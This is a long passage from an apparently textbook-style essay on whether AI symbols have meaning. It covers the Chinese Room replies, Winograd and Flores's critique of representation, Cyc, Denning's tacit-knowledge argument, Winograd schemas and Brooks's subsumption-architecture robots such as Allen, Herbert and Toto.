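Harnad's defence of robots relies on the difference between symbol manipulation and *transduction*, the conversion of one kind of physical signal into another. A camera, for example, converts light into voltages. You could follow rules on paper that describe what a camera does to light, but you wouldn't be converting any light, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn anything.

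If the man works only with the camera's output, he is doing only part of what the robot does, so his failure to understand doesn't show that the whole robot fails to understand. If he also does the camera's job, with his own eyes, he sees the cups and might soon notice which character goes with them.

Harnad accepts that Searle's argument works against purely symbolic models of the mind, because a person could carry out everything such a model does. It doesn't work against a system for which transduction is essential, and Harnad's own model combines symbols with transduction.

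A sceptic can still ask why adding a camera should make a computer understand anything if it understood nothing before. The camera may be a small device, with the computer doing everything else by ordinary symbol manipulation. Harnad's reply shows that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the robot, but it gives no reason to think that the robot understands. A thermostat is also a transducer of a sort, and few people think it understands temperature.

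### The causal powers of the brain

Searle thinks that people understand English because their brains have certain causal powers. He regards understanding as a biological product, like milk. A computer simulation of lactation doesn't produce milk, and he sees no reason why a simulation of understanding should produce understanding. He thinks anything else that understood would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, but not necessarily neurons. Martians might understand with a different chemistry, which he considers an empirical question.

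Some of Searle's critics suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces it with a system of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse and a man who opens and closes the valves according to English instructions. The pipes reproduce the pattern of firing and produce the right answers in Chinese. Searle thinks it is absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, because the system has the brain's formal structure but not its causal powers.

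Searle's comparison with milk assumes that a simulation can't produce understanding. Some simulations do produce the thing they simulate. If one computer simulates another that is playing chess, you can lose a real game to it. Searle would say that the computer doesn't know it is playing chess, just as he says that a computer that answers "4" when asked for 2 plus 2 has no idea that "4" means 4. But then the milk example isn't separate evidence for his view, because we have to agree with him about understanding before we accept the comparison.

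Searle also admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces understanding. Without knowing which of its powers are responsible, we can't check whether a robot's circuits have them too. Searle says that if we built a robot that behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to conclude that it had a mind, until we learned that a program explained its behaviour. But a complete account of someone's neurons might also explain their behaviour, and we wouldn't conclude that they had no mind. Searle can reply that we already know brains produce minds, but that doesn't settle whether a robot's circuits can.

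### Can syntax be enough for semantics?

In later work Searle often left out the room and argued from general principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives a 1990 version with three premises: programs are purely formal, or syntactic; minds have contents, or semantics; and syntax by itself isn't sufficient for semantics. The conclusion is that programs aren't sufficient for minds. Most of the controversy is about the third premise, which the story of the room is supposed to support.

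In *What Did You Mean by That?*, William Rapaport (2002) argues that the third premise is false. He starts from the usual view that syntax concerns the relations among symbols, while semantics concerns the relations between symbols and what they stand for. If a machine stores both the word "cup" and an internal representation of cups, both are tokens in one system, so a program can deal with the relation between them. Rapaport says the same is true of our brains, where words and concepts are both patterns of neurons firing.

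This might seem to postpone the problem, because the machine would also have to understand the internal representation. Rapaport accepts that we can't explain one set of tokens by another forever. At some point, he says, understanding a set of tokens is just being good at manipulating them. Some people understand school algebra this way. They can solve an equation by following rules for moving letters and numbers around, without ever thinking of the two sides as balancing.

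That is a plausible account of algebra, but it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Searle about the room. The man could receive a fourth batch, containing coded pictures of restaurants and rules for matching them with the other batches, and he would still say he had no idea what the story was about. Rapaport's account also leaves reference unexplained. Putnam could reinterpret any added internal representations along with the original tokens, since a permutation can change what all of them are about without affecting any relation among them.

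Rapaport doesn't regard this as a failure, because he thinks we don't need an outside point of view to understand or model cognition. In his example, someone warns you about a large bee hovering around you. He says that, strictly speaking, they are describing their own internal representation of it, though you had better beware if a real bee corresponds to that representation. But the real bee is the reason to beware, so while syntax may be enough for semantics in Rapaport's sense, in which meanings are other things in the head, CUP isn't about cups in that sense.

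Chalmers tries to save what is right about Searle's premise, which he reads as implying that a system can't have contents if it consists entirely of rule-following behaviour. He objects that the brain follows rules too, the laws of physics, and that each neuron fires or not regardless of what anything means. But this stretches the idea of following a rule. By Harnad's definition, a symbol system contains its rules and operates on them, whereas a brain obeys the laws of physics only as a falling stone does. Searle could therefore deny that brains are syntactic in the relevant sense.

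Chalmers's positive proposal, that syntax isn't enough for semantics *at the same level*, is more useful. In a traditional symbolic program, the rules manipulate the same tokens that are supposed to have meaning. The token ELEPHANT has no internal features that connect it with elephants, so it could just as well be named APPLE.

In many neural networks, by contrast, the computation works on individual nodes that aren't supposed to mean anything. A pattern of activity across many nodes represents an elephant, and the pattern's structure matters, so the network would stop working properly if you swapped the patterns for elephants and dogs. Similar things also get similar patterns, which lets the network respond sensibly to a new animal. Chalmers thinks such patterns, unlike simple tokens, have enough structure to carry a meaning of their own.

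This is a good reason to think that Searle's premise is more plausible for some programs than for others. But it doesn't fully answer the original thought experiment, because the man could calculate the activity of every node by hand and still not understand Chinese. When Paul and Patricia Churchland raised brain-like networks in 1990, Searle imagined a gymnasium full of English speakers who each do a small part of the work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it obvious that neither the individuals nor the whole group would understand Chinese. Chalmers would have to answer that the meaning belongs to the patterns and not to the people who calculate them. This is another form of the systems reply, but he can say more than its earlier defenders about where in the system the meaning is.

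### Reference and conscious understanding

When Searle denies that the robot understands, he may mean that its characters don't refer to anything, as when he says of computers that "the symbols don't symbolize anything". Or he may mean that neither the man nor the robot consciously understands the characters, as the man does the English stories. He doesn't separate these two claims, because he thinks that only a mind can give a symbol a meaning that doesn't depend on other people's interpretations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he equates this kind of meaning with conscious meaning, and according to Chalmers he thinks a mental state has content only if it is conscious or could become so.

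Suppose an engineer unplugs the robot's camera without telling the man and substitutes a computer-generated feed of a kitchen that doesn't exist. The feed produces exactly the characters that a real kitchen would have produced, so nothing changes for the man or in what the robot's program does. But when the character for "cup" arrives, there is no longer a cup for it to refer to. What a particular use of a character refers to can therefore depend on the camera, even if everything after the camera's output stays the same.

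Searle says that he could have exactly the same visual experience of a tree if the tree weren't there, as long as the right things were going on in his brain. Even a brain in a vat could have all his mental states, though most of those beliefs would then be false. Chalmers points out that connecting a system to its surroundings can't supply this kind of content, because the content doesn't depend on the surroundings. On this view the robot reply is bound to fail, but so is any theory that explains content by links to the world, even when it is applied to people.

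Twin Earth shows why this kind of content can't be the whole of meaning. The two speakers had the same thing in mind when they said "water" but were talking about different things, so something outside their minds must have determined what they were talking about. Chalmers therefore treats grounding the two kinds of content as separate projects. *Causal grounding* connects a representation with what it refers to, for example by making real dogs trigger DOG. *Internal grounding* gives the representation enough structure to have content of its own.

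Grounding could plausibly supply reference. If some causal or teleosemantic theory is right, then a robot with suitable links to cups has a symbol for cups, even though the man inside can't read it. There is still no agreed account of which links are suitable, but that problem is older than Searle's argument.

The case that grounding could supply conscious understanding is weaker. None of these theories explains why a robot would be conscious of anything because its symbols are caused by cups or were selected for detecting them. Searle doesn't explain why a brain's causal powers would produce consciousness either, and Harnad's point about transduction means that the thought experiment can't rule out consciousness in the robot. But if the robot's symbols do refer, its sentence "The stove is on" is true or false depending on the stove, whether or not the robot is conscious.

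## What did Winograd and Flores find missing from representations?

Whether "The stove is on" is true can depend on why someone asks. If every burner is off but the pilot light is lit, a cook will say the stove is off, but someone about to spray insecticide should count it as on. A robot with a reliable link to the stove would still have to work out which answer the person wants. In 1986 Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argued that programmers can't supply general rules for such cases, because people apply words against a background they could never fully state. This was a surprising position for Winograd, who had written one of the best-known programs for understanding English.

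### SHRDLU's blocks

Winograd wrote that program, SHRDLU, at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed English sentences about coloured blocks and pyramids on a table, and a robot arm moved the objects around. The computer simulated both the arm and the table and drew them on a screen (*SHRDLU the Robot*).

SHRDLU turned a phrase into a small search program. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", the search went roughly like this:

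1. find a block;
2. check that it is red;
3. check that its sides are equal;
4. find a pyramid;
5. check that the block supports it.

If any check failed, the program went back and tried another object. It could also use the scene to interpret an ambiguous sentence. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" might refer to a pyramid already on the block or to a block already in the box, and SHRDLU could check where the objects were.

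SHRDLU could also learn new words. It didn't know "steeple", so the user told it that a steeple is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. It could then say whether there were any steeples on the table, and build one. SHRDLU already had tests for everything in the definition, so it could use the definition the way someone who already knows a grounding set uses a dictionary.

These tests gave SHRDLU's words very clear application conditions. An object was a cube or it wasn't, and it had exactly one colour from a short list. Nobody could saw a corner off a block, so the program never had to classify a damaged cube. No block could roll off the table unnoticed, because the same computer simulated the blocks and kept track of them. The tests would have been of little use outside this simulated world, even for real blocks in bad light.

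Winograd knew that ordinary English required much more. In an example from Winograd (1973), Sam and Bill hoped to take some girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". We take "they" to mean Sam and Bill because the person who invites someone to the movies usually pays. A programmer could add that as a rule, but it would give the wrong answer if the girls had offered to pay, and a rule about offers would need exceptions of its own. A programmer can list all the exceptions for blocks on a table, but it is much less clear that anyone could do so for an evening out.

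### From background to blindness

Flores had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, where he had worked on using cybernetics to run organisations. According to the preface to *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, he and Winograd found that their intuitions about language and thought fitted poorly with computer science, and much better with the work of the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer and the biologist Humberto Maturana.

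The argument of Winograd and Flores (1986), in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, has roughly five steps:

1. People usually act without describing to themselves what they are acting on. Their example, from Heidegger, is a person hammering, who relies on the hammer without thinking about it. The hammer is part of a *background*, along with the bench, the nails and the point of the job.
2. Objects and properties become explicit when something goes wrong, which they call a *breakdown*. If the hammer's head comes loose, the person suddenly has to think about the hammer and how its head is attached.
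3. Nobody can make the whole background explicit, because any attempt to state part of it relies on the rest.
4. A programmer has to choose in advance which objects and properties a program will represent. This choice creates *blindness* to everything else.
5. When something outside the chosen list matters, a person can notice it and find words for it, but the program can't. Its symbols therefore mean something only within what the designer foresaw.

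Suppose the household robot's model records where each cup is, whether it is clean and whether it is full. One evening the owner leaves contact lenses to soak in a cup. The next morning the robot finds a little clear liquid in the cup, empties the cup into the sink and pours coffee. A programmer could add a token for contact lenses, but the next cup might contain a wasp that someone trapped and meant to release, which the programmer probably didn't anticipate either.

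Terry Winograd later wrote that AI techniques are to the mind what bureaucracy is to people's dealings with one another. The comparison illustrates blindness well. A form with boxes for "married" and "single" is quick to process because the clerk can ignore everything else about the applicant. But it works badly for someone whose spouse has been missing for six years, and the clerk may see the problem but have nowhere on the form to record it.

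Maturana disputed the idea that a creature must be using representations if it behaves well. He first studied the frog's visual system, and his later work on colour made him doubt that vision maps a colourful world onto the nervous system. *A More General Critique of AI* describes a stick lit by a white light from one side and a red light from the other. One of its shadows looks green, though neither lamp is green. Maturana concluded that the nervous system helps to produce the colours we see. In his view, light changes the state of the frog's nervous system and the frog snaps, and only an observer says that the frog represented a fly.

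This doesn't show that the frog has no representations. Teleosemantics is a theory of why the signal could be about food or small dark things even if no observer ever said so. But to explain the robot's mistake with the lenses, Winograd and Flores need only the weaker and much more plausible claim that people don't represent everything they rely on.

The last step of their argument is weaker than the others. The robot's inability to cope with contact lenses doesn't imply that CUP has stopped meaning cup. The robot correctly identified the cup but wrongly treated it as available. Similarly, nobody in 1750 foresaw Twin Earth, but if Putnam is right, "water" already didn't apply to XYZ. A designer's or speaker's failure to foresee a case can limit how well they use a symbol without limiting what it refers to.

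### Water in an eggplant

In Winograd and Flores's best-known example, one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first looks, can't see any, and asks where it is. The second replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

Defining "water" more narrowly, perhaps as liquid water in a large enough quantity to drink, would change the answer to no, but that answer would mislead someone who wants to store a chemical that reacts with moisture. They need to know about the eggplant, and not knowing would lead to a ruined sample or worse. Someone who wants to fill a steam iron might need yet another definition. Winograd and Flores conclude that a useful answer has to be relevant to the background of the question, including the purpose behind it.

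A good objection to drawing conclusions about meaning from this example is that the eggplant does contain water, so the reply is annoying rather than false. Perhaps "water" refers to the same stuff in every version of the story, and the purpose affects only which true answers are worth giving. On this view, the second person understands the word but lacks consideration for the questioner.

The objection seems mostly right about "water", although weak tea contains a larger proportion of H₂O than seawater does, and we call only the seawater "water". The objection is much weaker for other words. If a refrigerator contains only a jar of mustard, "The refrigerator is empty" can be true when a hungry person says it and false when said to movers about to tip the refrigerator on its side. Here the purpose seems to affect whether the sentence is true, not just whether it is helpful. So no fixed test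 for "empty" will give the right answer every time, even for a system that can perceive everything in the refrigerator.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, liked the refrigerator question. In *Winograd's vagueness*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that he would defend the tradition the book attacked, but complained that Winograd hadn't presented any of the attack for him to answer. He said such a defence would have to concede that some of the book's examples caused trouble for existing formal methods, and he named two methods that might handle them with more work.

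One of these was *non-monotonic reasoning*, in which new information can make a program withdraw a conclusion. The program might assume that a question about water is about drinking water, then drop the assumption on learning about the chemical. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The other was to make contexts into things that a program can reason about. In the notation that McCarthy later used, ist(c, p) means that the statement p is true in the context c:

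ist(thirst, there is no water in the refrigerator)

ist(damp, there is water in the refrigerator)

A program can store both lines without contradicting itself. It can then answer correctly if it knows which context it is in.

The program would still need a way to determine which context applies, and Schank's scripts had the same difficulty. A program with one script for restaurants and another for birthday parties has to choose between them when a family goes out to celebrate a birthday. If it chooses by following further rules, those rules need a description of the situation, and somebody has to decide what that description should include. Adding a context for choosing contexts doesn't solve the problem, because the program would then have to choose that context too.

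This regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain how contexts are recognised using explicit rules alone. It doesn't prove that machines can't recognise contexts, because people recognise them with finite brains. Something in the brain must eventually respond to the situation without consulting another rule, and a machine might be able to do that too.

### Can a program notice what it has missed?

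The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several reviews of the book in 1987, including one by Stefik and Bobrow (1987). Daniel Bobrow had worked with Winograd on KRL, a language for representing knowledge in programs. William Clancey, who had built programs for teaching medical diagnosis, wrote another review. According to his summary, the main difference between people and programs is that people produce new representations from an unformalised background when they need to cope with something new. A program contains only objects and properties that someone selected beforehand, and has no basis for going beyond them in a breakdown.

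This was a fair description of SHRDLU. It could learn "steeple" because a steeple is made of cubes and pyramids, but no definition in its vocabulary could have taught it "fragile" or "borrowed". The description is less clearly true of programs that learn. De Blanc's agent replaced its model of a four-square corridor with a five-square model, so it went beyond its original list of objects. Its sensors and actions stayed the same, but a person's eyes and hands don't usually change during a breakdown either.

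In *A Symbol Is Not A Symbol* (1989), Dahlbäck drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget to try to reconcile the two sides. He thought they were using "symbol" in different senses. A child who pretends that a shoe box is a bed knows that it isn't one and uses it to bring an absent bed to mind. Dahlbäck reserved the strict sense of "symbol" for this kind of use. A program's tokens need only designate things in Newell's sense, which doesn't require the program to treat anything as a stand-in for something else.

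On this account, the critics are right that most human skill involves no symbols in the strict sense. But people also use words and images to plan and solve problems, and programs can take over much of that work. Dahlbäck's example is chess. Players had spent centuries putting their knowledge into a form they could teach one another, and programmers could adapt it for computers. He therefore thought the critics were wrong to predict limits in advance. How far programs could go would depend on whether people found ways to symbolise knowledge that nobody had needed to write down before.

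The distinction is helpful, but Dahlbäck's argument that programs lack symbols in the strict sense has a gap. He points out that surgeons can cause visual experiences by electrically stimulating a patient's neurons, and that a neuron reacts the same way wherever the signal comes from. He compares a running program to such neurons and says it makes no sense to ask what the input means to the program. But the patient's brain is made of such neurons, and the patient can still pretend that a shoe box is a bed. What is true of each local reaction needn't be true of the whole system, a point also made in the systems reply to Searle.

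Dahlbäck also assumed that a programmer has to supply everything a computer knows. In 2017 the program AlphaZero learned to play chess far better than any person by playing against itself, given only the rules and none of those centuries of advice. It still couldn't have noticed that its opponent was falling asleep, because its designers had decided that only the pieces and the rules mattered.

### Writing the background down

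If expert programs fail because they lack common sense, the most direct solution is to write the common sense down. Douglas Lenat began doing this in 1984 with a project called Cyc. His staff entered facts in a logical language that let the program draw conclusions from them. For example, they entered that people sleep at night and that you can't be in two places at once. After 40 years, Cyc contained about 25 million of these facts.

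Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, criticised the project in a 1991 paper, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He objected, among other things, that Lenat and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum treated a statement's meaning as independent of how anyone uses it. Smith thought that meaning depends on use and on the user's situation. If he is right, each statement needs a use to give it a definite meaning, so adding 25 million other statements would not make the meaning of "There is water in the refrigerator" any clearer.

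Cyc's designers tried to deal with context by dividing its facts into *microtheories*. Cyc could then include the statement that vampires don't exist and also, in a microtheory for the novel, the statement that Dracula is a vampire. This stops the statements from contradicting each other, and it is close to what McCarthy had in mind. But Cyc then has to select the right microtheory for a question, which is the same problem that scripts have.

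A fact in a database that appears to have no author can also be meaningful to the person who typed it in. The people at Cyc knew what they meant by "sleep", so their statements had at least that derived meaning. Smith's criticism weakens the hope that Cyc would one day understand the statements by itself more than it weakens the idea that the database could be useful.

### Denning's tacit knowledge

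The computer scientist Peter Denning (2026) revives the argument in *Turing's Mistake*, a book about the whole field. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, gives its main claims. Denning uses the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but can't put into words or symbols, such as how to play a violin beautifully. It also includes common sense, feelings, dealings with other people, and culture. He thinks words get their meaning from this knowledge. Since machines can process only what someone has encoded for them, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode, he concludes that language models manipulate words without understanding them.

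Denning cites Cyc's failure to make programs into experts as evidence that much expert knowledge can't be stated as propositions. The failure fits his explanation, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Cyc may instead have needed many more facts or a better way to find the relevant ones.

A bigger problem is that "encode" can mean either stating knowledge as instructions or recording a skilled performance. A violinist can't write down instructions that would make a beginner play well, but it is easy to record the sound and the movements of the bow. A neural network can learn from such recordings without anybody stating what it should learn. Denning himself says that neural networks will develop a *machine tacit knowledge* that people can't understand. If so, a machine can have knowledge that nobody has put into words. He can still say that this knowledge differs from ours, but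 he then needs to show which differences matter for the meaning of a word.

Driving is a useful test because Hubert Dreyfus said computers could never do it. He argued, as Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine*, that driving relies on human skills that nobody can turn into explicit instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins also thought computers would never drive, but his reason was that driving depends on knowledge people have collectively. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Dreyfus may well have been right that nobody could write the instructions, but engineers didn't have to, since much of the skill came from training on data. A designer's foresight still matters, though, because the taxis operate only in areas that their companies have chosen and tested.

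Denning and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse make a more specific argument about language in an earlier column for Communications of the ACM, "Can Machines Be in Language?" A language model learns from text, and people don't write about their tacit knowledge because they are mostly unaware of it. Denning and Rousse therefore think a model is unlikely to be able to infer the background statistically.

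But people can leave evidence of something in writing without stating it. Few writers explain that whoever invites a friend to the movies usually pays, but many describe evenings when that happened. One test of whether programs can use such evidence is the *Winograd schema*, named after Winograd. It uses two sentences that differ by one word, and the change reverses the answer to a question about them (Quanta Magazine, 2021). If I pour water from a bottle into a cup until it is full, "it" is the cup, but if I pour until it is empty, "it" is the bottle. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the test in 2012 as a more objective measure of understanding than conversation. Davis and Morgenstern later acknowledged, in a paper with other researchers, that by 2019 language models tuned on such problems were getting more than 90% of them right.

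The high scores don't prove that the models understand cups, because some of the problems could be solved from associations between words, without the reasoning they were meant to require. But the scores do count against the claim that text contains too little of the background for a program to learn from. Chatbots now handle the refrigerator question easily. They usually take it to be about something to drink, and bring up the vegetables if you mention a chemical that has to stay dry. This is weak evidence, because the example has been in print for forty years and the models may have been trained on it.

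Denning also predicts that language models won't produce conversation indistinguishable from a person's, though according to the column some can already pass the Turing test. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people disagree about whether language models have passed it and what passing would show. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted with a person and a program at the same time picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The researchers had supplied some of the context by telling the model to play a particular kind of person, and the conversations lasted only five minutes. A chat that short may not reveal much of what Denning calls culture, but the result still counts against his prediction.

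The column also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how well a model answers. Denning and Rousse say that people use language to make commitments and look after things they care about, and that machines can't care about anything. When you tell a thirsty friend that there is water in the refrigerator, you take some responsibility for that being true, and your friend can blame you if the only water is inside an eggplant. If the correct use of "water" depends on a purpose, a chatbot can apply the word correctly by working out the purpose of the person asking. Like a waiter, it doesn't need to be thirsty itself. But in that case the standard of correctness comes from the user, as it does for the vending machine in Panama, and the chatbot's success doesn't settle whether its words have any meaning of their own.

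## Did Brooks's robots show that symbols are unnecessary?

According to Winograd and Flores, a program cannot take account of anything its designer left off the list of things it represents. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, wanted to do without such a list. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) claims that the need for traditional symbols "soon fades entirely" once a robot has the right connections to the world. If he is right, a good robot will have no symbols whose meaning needs explaining.

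### The physical grounding hypothesis

Brooks offered his *physical grounding hypothesis* as a rival to Newell and Simon's claim about symbol systems. The hypothesis is that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. In practice, a robot must get all its knowledge from sensors and express all its goals in movement. Typed input and output don't count, so Sloman's program with only a text terminal would not meet this requirement.

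Brooks's main complaint about symbols is that the right description of a scene depends on the task. A program that reasons with symbols needs a perception system to supply them, and researchers had usually assumed that one description would do for every purpose. In a standard puzzle, a monkey has to move a box and climb on it to reach some bananas. A program can solve this with tokens for boxes, for bananas and for one thing being above another, but those tokens don't help it decide whether the bananas are rotten.

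Brooks also argues from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. He infers that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings. But perhaps evolution sped up because symbols are so powerful, in which case engineers should start with them. Brooks replies that robots based on symbols had worked worse than his. That is a reason to prefer his robots to others of the 1980s, but it is weak evidence about why evolution took so long.

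The older robots had serious problems. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes several that sensed the world, built a model of it, planned a route through the model and then moved. They were extremely slow, even in surroundings that researchers had partly arranged for them. One, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

### How one layer overrules another

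Brooks's alternative was the *subsumption architecture*, which builds a robot in layers:

1. The designer starts with one complete behaviour, such as avoiding collisions, that runs all the way from sensors to motors.
2. Once it works, the designer leaves it alone and adds a second behaviour, which runs at the same time.
3. Where the two would conflict, the designer connects the new layer to wires in the old one, so that it can interrupt the messages there.

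Each layer is a network of finite state machines. Each machine has a fixed number of states and switches between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The messages are small numbers.

A new layer can interrupt an old one by *inhibition* or *suppression*. In inhibition, a message from the new layer briefly blocks a wire. In suppression, it blocks the wire and also sends its own message along it, which the receiving machine treats as if it came from the usual source. On most of the robots, a block lasted two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer took over again when the block ended, without a central program to switch control back.

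The first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance. If a wall one metre ahead pushes the robot back with a strength of 1, a chair two metres to the left pushes it right with a strength of ¼. The sum of these forces points about 14 degrees from straight back, towards the robot's right. Allen moved in the direction of the sum if it was large enough, and a separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone came near, then moved away.

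The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a new random heading and added it to the forces from the echoes. The result suppressed the first layer's choice of direction, but the stopping reflex worked as before.

The third layer used the sonar to find distant places and steered towards them, suppressing the random heading. The forces from nearby objects still pushed Allen off course, so this layer measured how far the wheels had taken the robot and corrected the heading. It could get Allen around a chair without receiving any message about a chair.

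This takes very little machinery. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars with three sensors at the front and one at the back, and every signal inside them was a single bit. Their whole three-layer program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drew a car towards moving objects and another stopped it from hitting them, so the car seemed to follow things at a short distance. A robot in a later experiment used a camera to follow whatever moved, including a pink plastic flamingo and a drinking mug, although nothing in its program stood for a mug or even for an object.

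### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert was more ambitious. It wandered through offices looking for empty soda cans to take from people's desks. Jon Connell, who programmed it, let it keep no information for longer than three seconds. The modules that produced its behaviour also sent each other no messages. They coordinated through the world:

1. A laser system found something shaped like a can and drove Herbert until its arm was in front of it.
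2. The arm's modules monitored the wheels. When the wheels stopped, the arm began to search.
3. Sensors on the arm found the can, and the arm moved the hand until there was a finger on each side.
4. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.
5. The arm pulled back, and Herbert set off for the place it had started from.

Herbert found its way back without a map. It followed rules such as turning left after going south through a doorway, with one set of rules for going out and another for coming back. It used the return rules when an object held its fingers apart, and the outbound rules otherwise.

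Herbert did the separate parts of its task well. Brooks reports more than 100 successful grasps and many hours of navigation, but he mentions only one run in which the robot did the whole job, from leaving to returning with a can. Its chips tended to work loose from their sockets within about 15 minutes.

Brooks rightly says that observers were mistaken to think Herbert was planning routes and building maps, but some of its states may still have been about something. Herbert used the gap between its fingers as another robot might use a stored statement, "I have a can". The gap could also mislead Herbert, because the hand closed on anything that broke the beam. Brooks counts this as an advantage, since a person could simply hand Herbert a can. But if someone handed it a pepper mill, Herbert would presumably take it home as if it were a can.

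Whether this would be a mistake depends on whether the gap means that Herbert has a can or only that there is something between its fingers. The same dispute arises over the frog and the black dot, but Herbert's designers can settle it by saying what they built the hand for. So Brooks had removed the tokens that looked like words, but one could still ask what the robot's other states were about.

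### Using the world as its own model

Brooks summed up his approach by saying that "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

Working without a stored model does prevent one kind of error. Suppose a household robot's model contains the statement that there is a cup on the table, and the owner moves the cup while the robot is fetching the coffee. If the robot relies on its model, it pours coffee onto the table. A robot like Herbert stores nothing about where cups are and looks for one when it is ready to pour, so it has no outdated statement to act on.

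A robot's wiring can still depend on a false assumption. Herbert's arm began searching when the wheels stopped, which worked only if the wheels usually stopped in front of a can. Nobody had stored this assumption as a sentence, so Herbert couldn't check or revise it, but it could still be false.

The more serious limitation is that a robot can sense only what is within reach of its sensors now. It can't sense a cup in a closed cupboard, where the cup was yesterday, or what would happen if it stacked six cups on a tray. Sensing more often doesn't help with any of these. Astronomers found Neptune by looking, but they knew where to look because Le Verrier had modeled a planet nobody had identified yet.

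Kirsh (1991) develops this objection in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks. He takes Brooks to claim that about 97% of what people do requires no concepts, and grants that the figure isn't silly. Solving a jigsaw puzzle takes intelligence of a sort, but at each step you can find out whether a piece fits by looking or trying. A correct piece never causes trouble later, so you don't need to plan ahead. Similarly, a robot that has to go through doors might need to detect only a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the right arrangement, provided nothing else in the building looks like that.

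For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to pick out what several things have in common and combine it with other concepts. Someone with the concept of red can consider whether an apple is red, or whether some paint is, even when neither is in sight. He thinks people need concepts when what they can currently perceive doesn't settle what to do. His examples include:

- predicting what other people will do;
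- preparing for events that haven't happened yet;
- following a recipe or taking advice, which someone else has stated from a different point of view;
- solving problems such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot.

Making tea involves both kinds of activity. Something like Brooks's layers could handle the pouring and stirring. But the person making the tea also has to put out enough cups for the guests, and can't see from the kitchen how many there are. Advice can even change what we see. If you hear that a friend has broken his legs, you will expect someone on crutches and can recognise him from farther away.

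For Kirsh, a concept groups many views of a thing and also allows inferences about it. A child may refuse to hit a dog because it would hurt the dog, although being easily hurt isn't something the child can see. Grouping and inference are the two halves of meaning in Dummett and Brandom. Herbert had a version of the grouping for soda cans but almost none of the inference, rather like the parrot that squawks "red".

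Kirsh's examples show that a robot needs something to stand in for what is absent. It is less clear that the stand-in has to be a symbol in his sense, one that the robot can combine with others. He admits that a network of finite state machines can encode a simple future, but argues that the number of states becomes unmanageable as the possibilities multiply. For example, a single machine that recorded whether each of ten cups was clean would need 1,024 (2¹⁰) states. Brooks could avoid this by giving each cup its own machine with two states. But then somebody would have to wire in another machine whenever the owner bought a cup, unless the robot had spare machines and could assign them itself.

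### Did representation return with Toto?

Maja Mataric programmed the robot Toto in layers. The lower layers followed walls and avoided collisions, and another layer recognised landmarks such as corridors, walls and clutter. When Toto reached a new landmark, an unused part of the network became assigned to that place and formed links with the parts assigned to neighbouring places. These linked parts made up a map, although no central program stored or read it.

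To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button on the robot. This activated the part of the network for that place, and the activation spread along the links from neighbour to neighbour. When it reached the part for Toto's current position, it indicated which way to go next. Toto could therefore travel to a corridor that its sonar couldn't detect from where it was. Mataric later had Toto compare the landmarks it met with the ones expected from its map, so that it could recover after getting lost.

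Toto's map is surely a representation. Toto used it to get around, whereas the map of Lisbon in the first section needed people to interpret it. Toto's map could also be wrong. If somebody blocked a corridor, the links would still direct Toto through it.

Brooks denied that this was a retreat. He said he had rejected traditional symbolic representations and explicit goals, and had always allowed partial models that suit a particular task. That is a fair defence of his position, but not of the slogan that a robot should use the world as its own model, since Toto used a model to represent distant corridors it couldn't sense.

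But Toto's map wasn't made of symbols in Harnad's sense. The part of the network that represented a corridor couldn't be moved or copied into another structure, so Toto couldn't represent that the corridor was dirty, or that it was longer than another one. By Kirsh's standard, Toto had no concept of a corridor. Toto represented absent things without being a symbol system, which Harnad's definition allows.

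### Are the robots' signals symbols?

Herbert Simon had proposed with Newell that intelligence requires a symbol system. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". They define a symbol as a pattern that can designate something, and they require a symbol system to compare such patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match. Brooks's robot Allen, for example, converted sonar readings into numbers, the numbers into a force, and the force into a command to the motors.

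They also argue that symbol systems don't have to plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves it by storing a stack of goals, and fails completely if someone secretly moves a disk. Another program looks for the largest disk that isn't yet on the target peg. If something is blocking that disk, it looks for the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one first. This second program consists of ordinary symbolic rules, but it uses the world as its own model, so it needs no stored picture of the puzzle and can carry on after an interruption.

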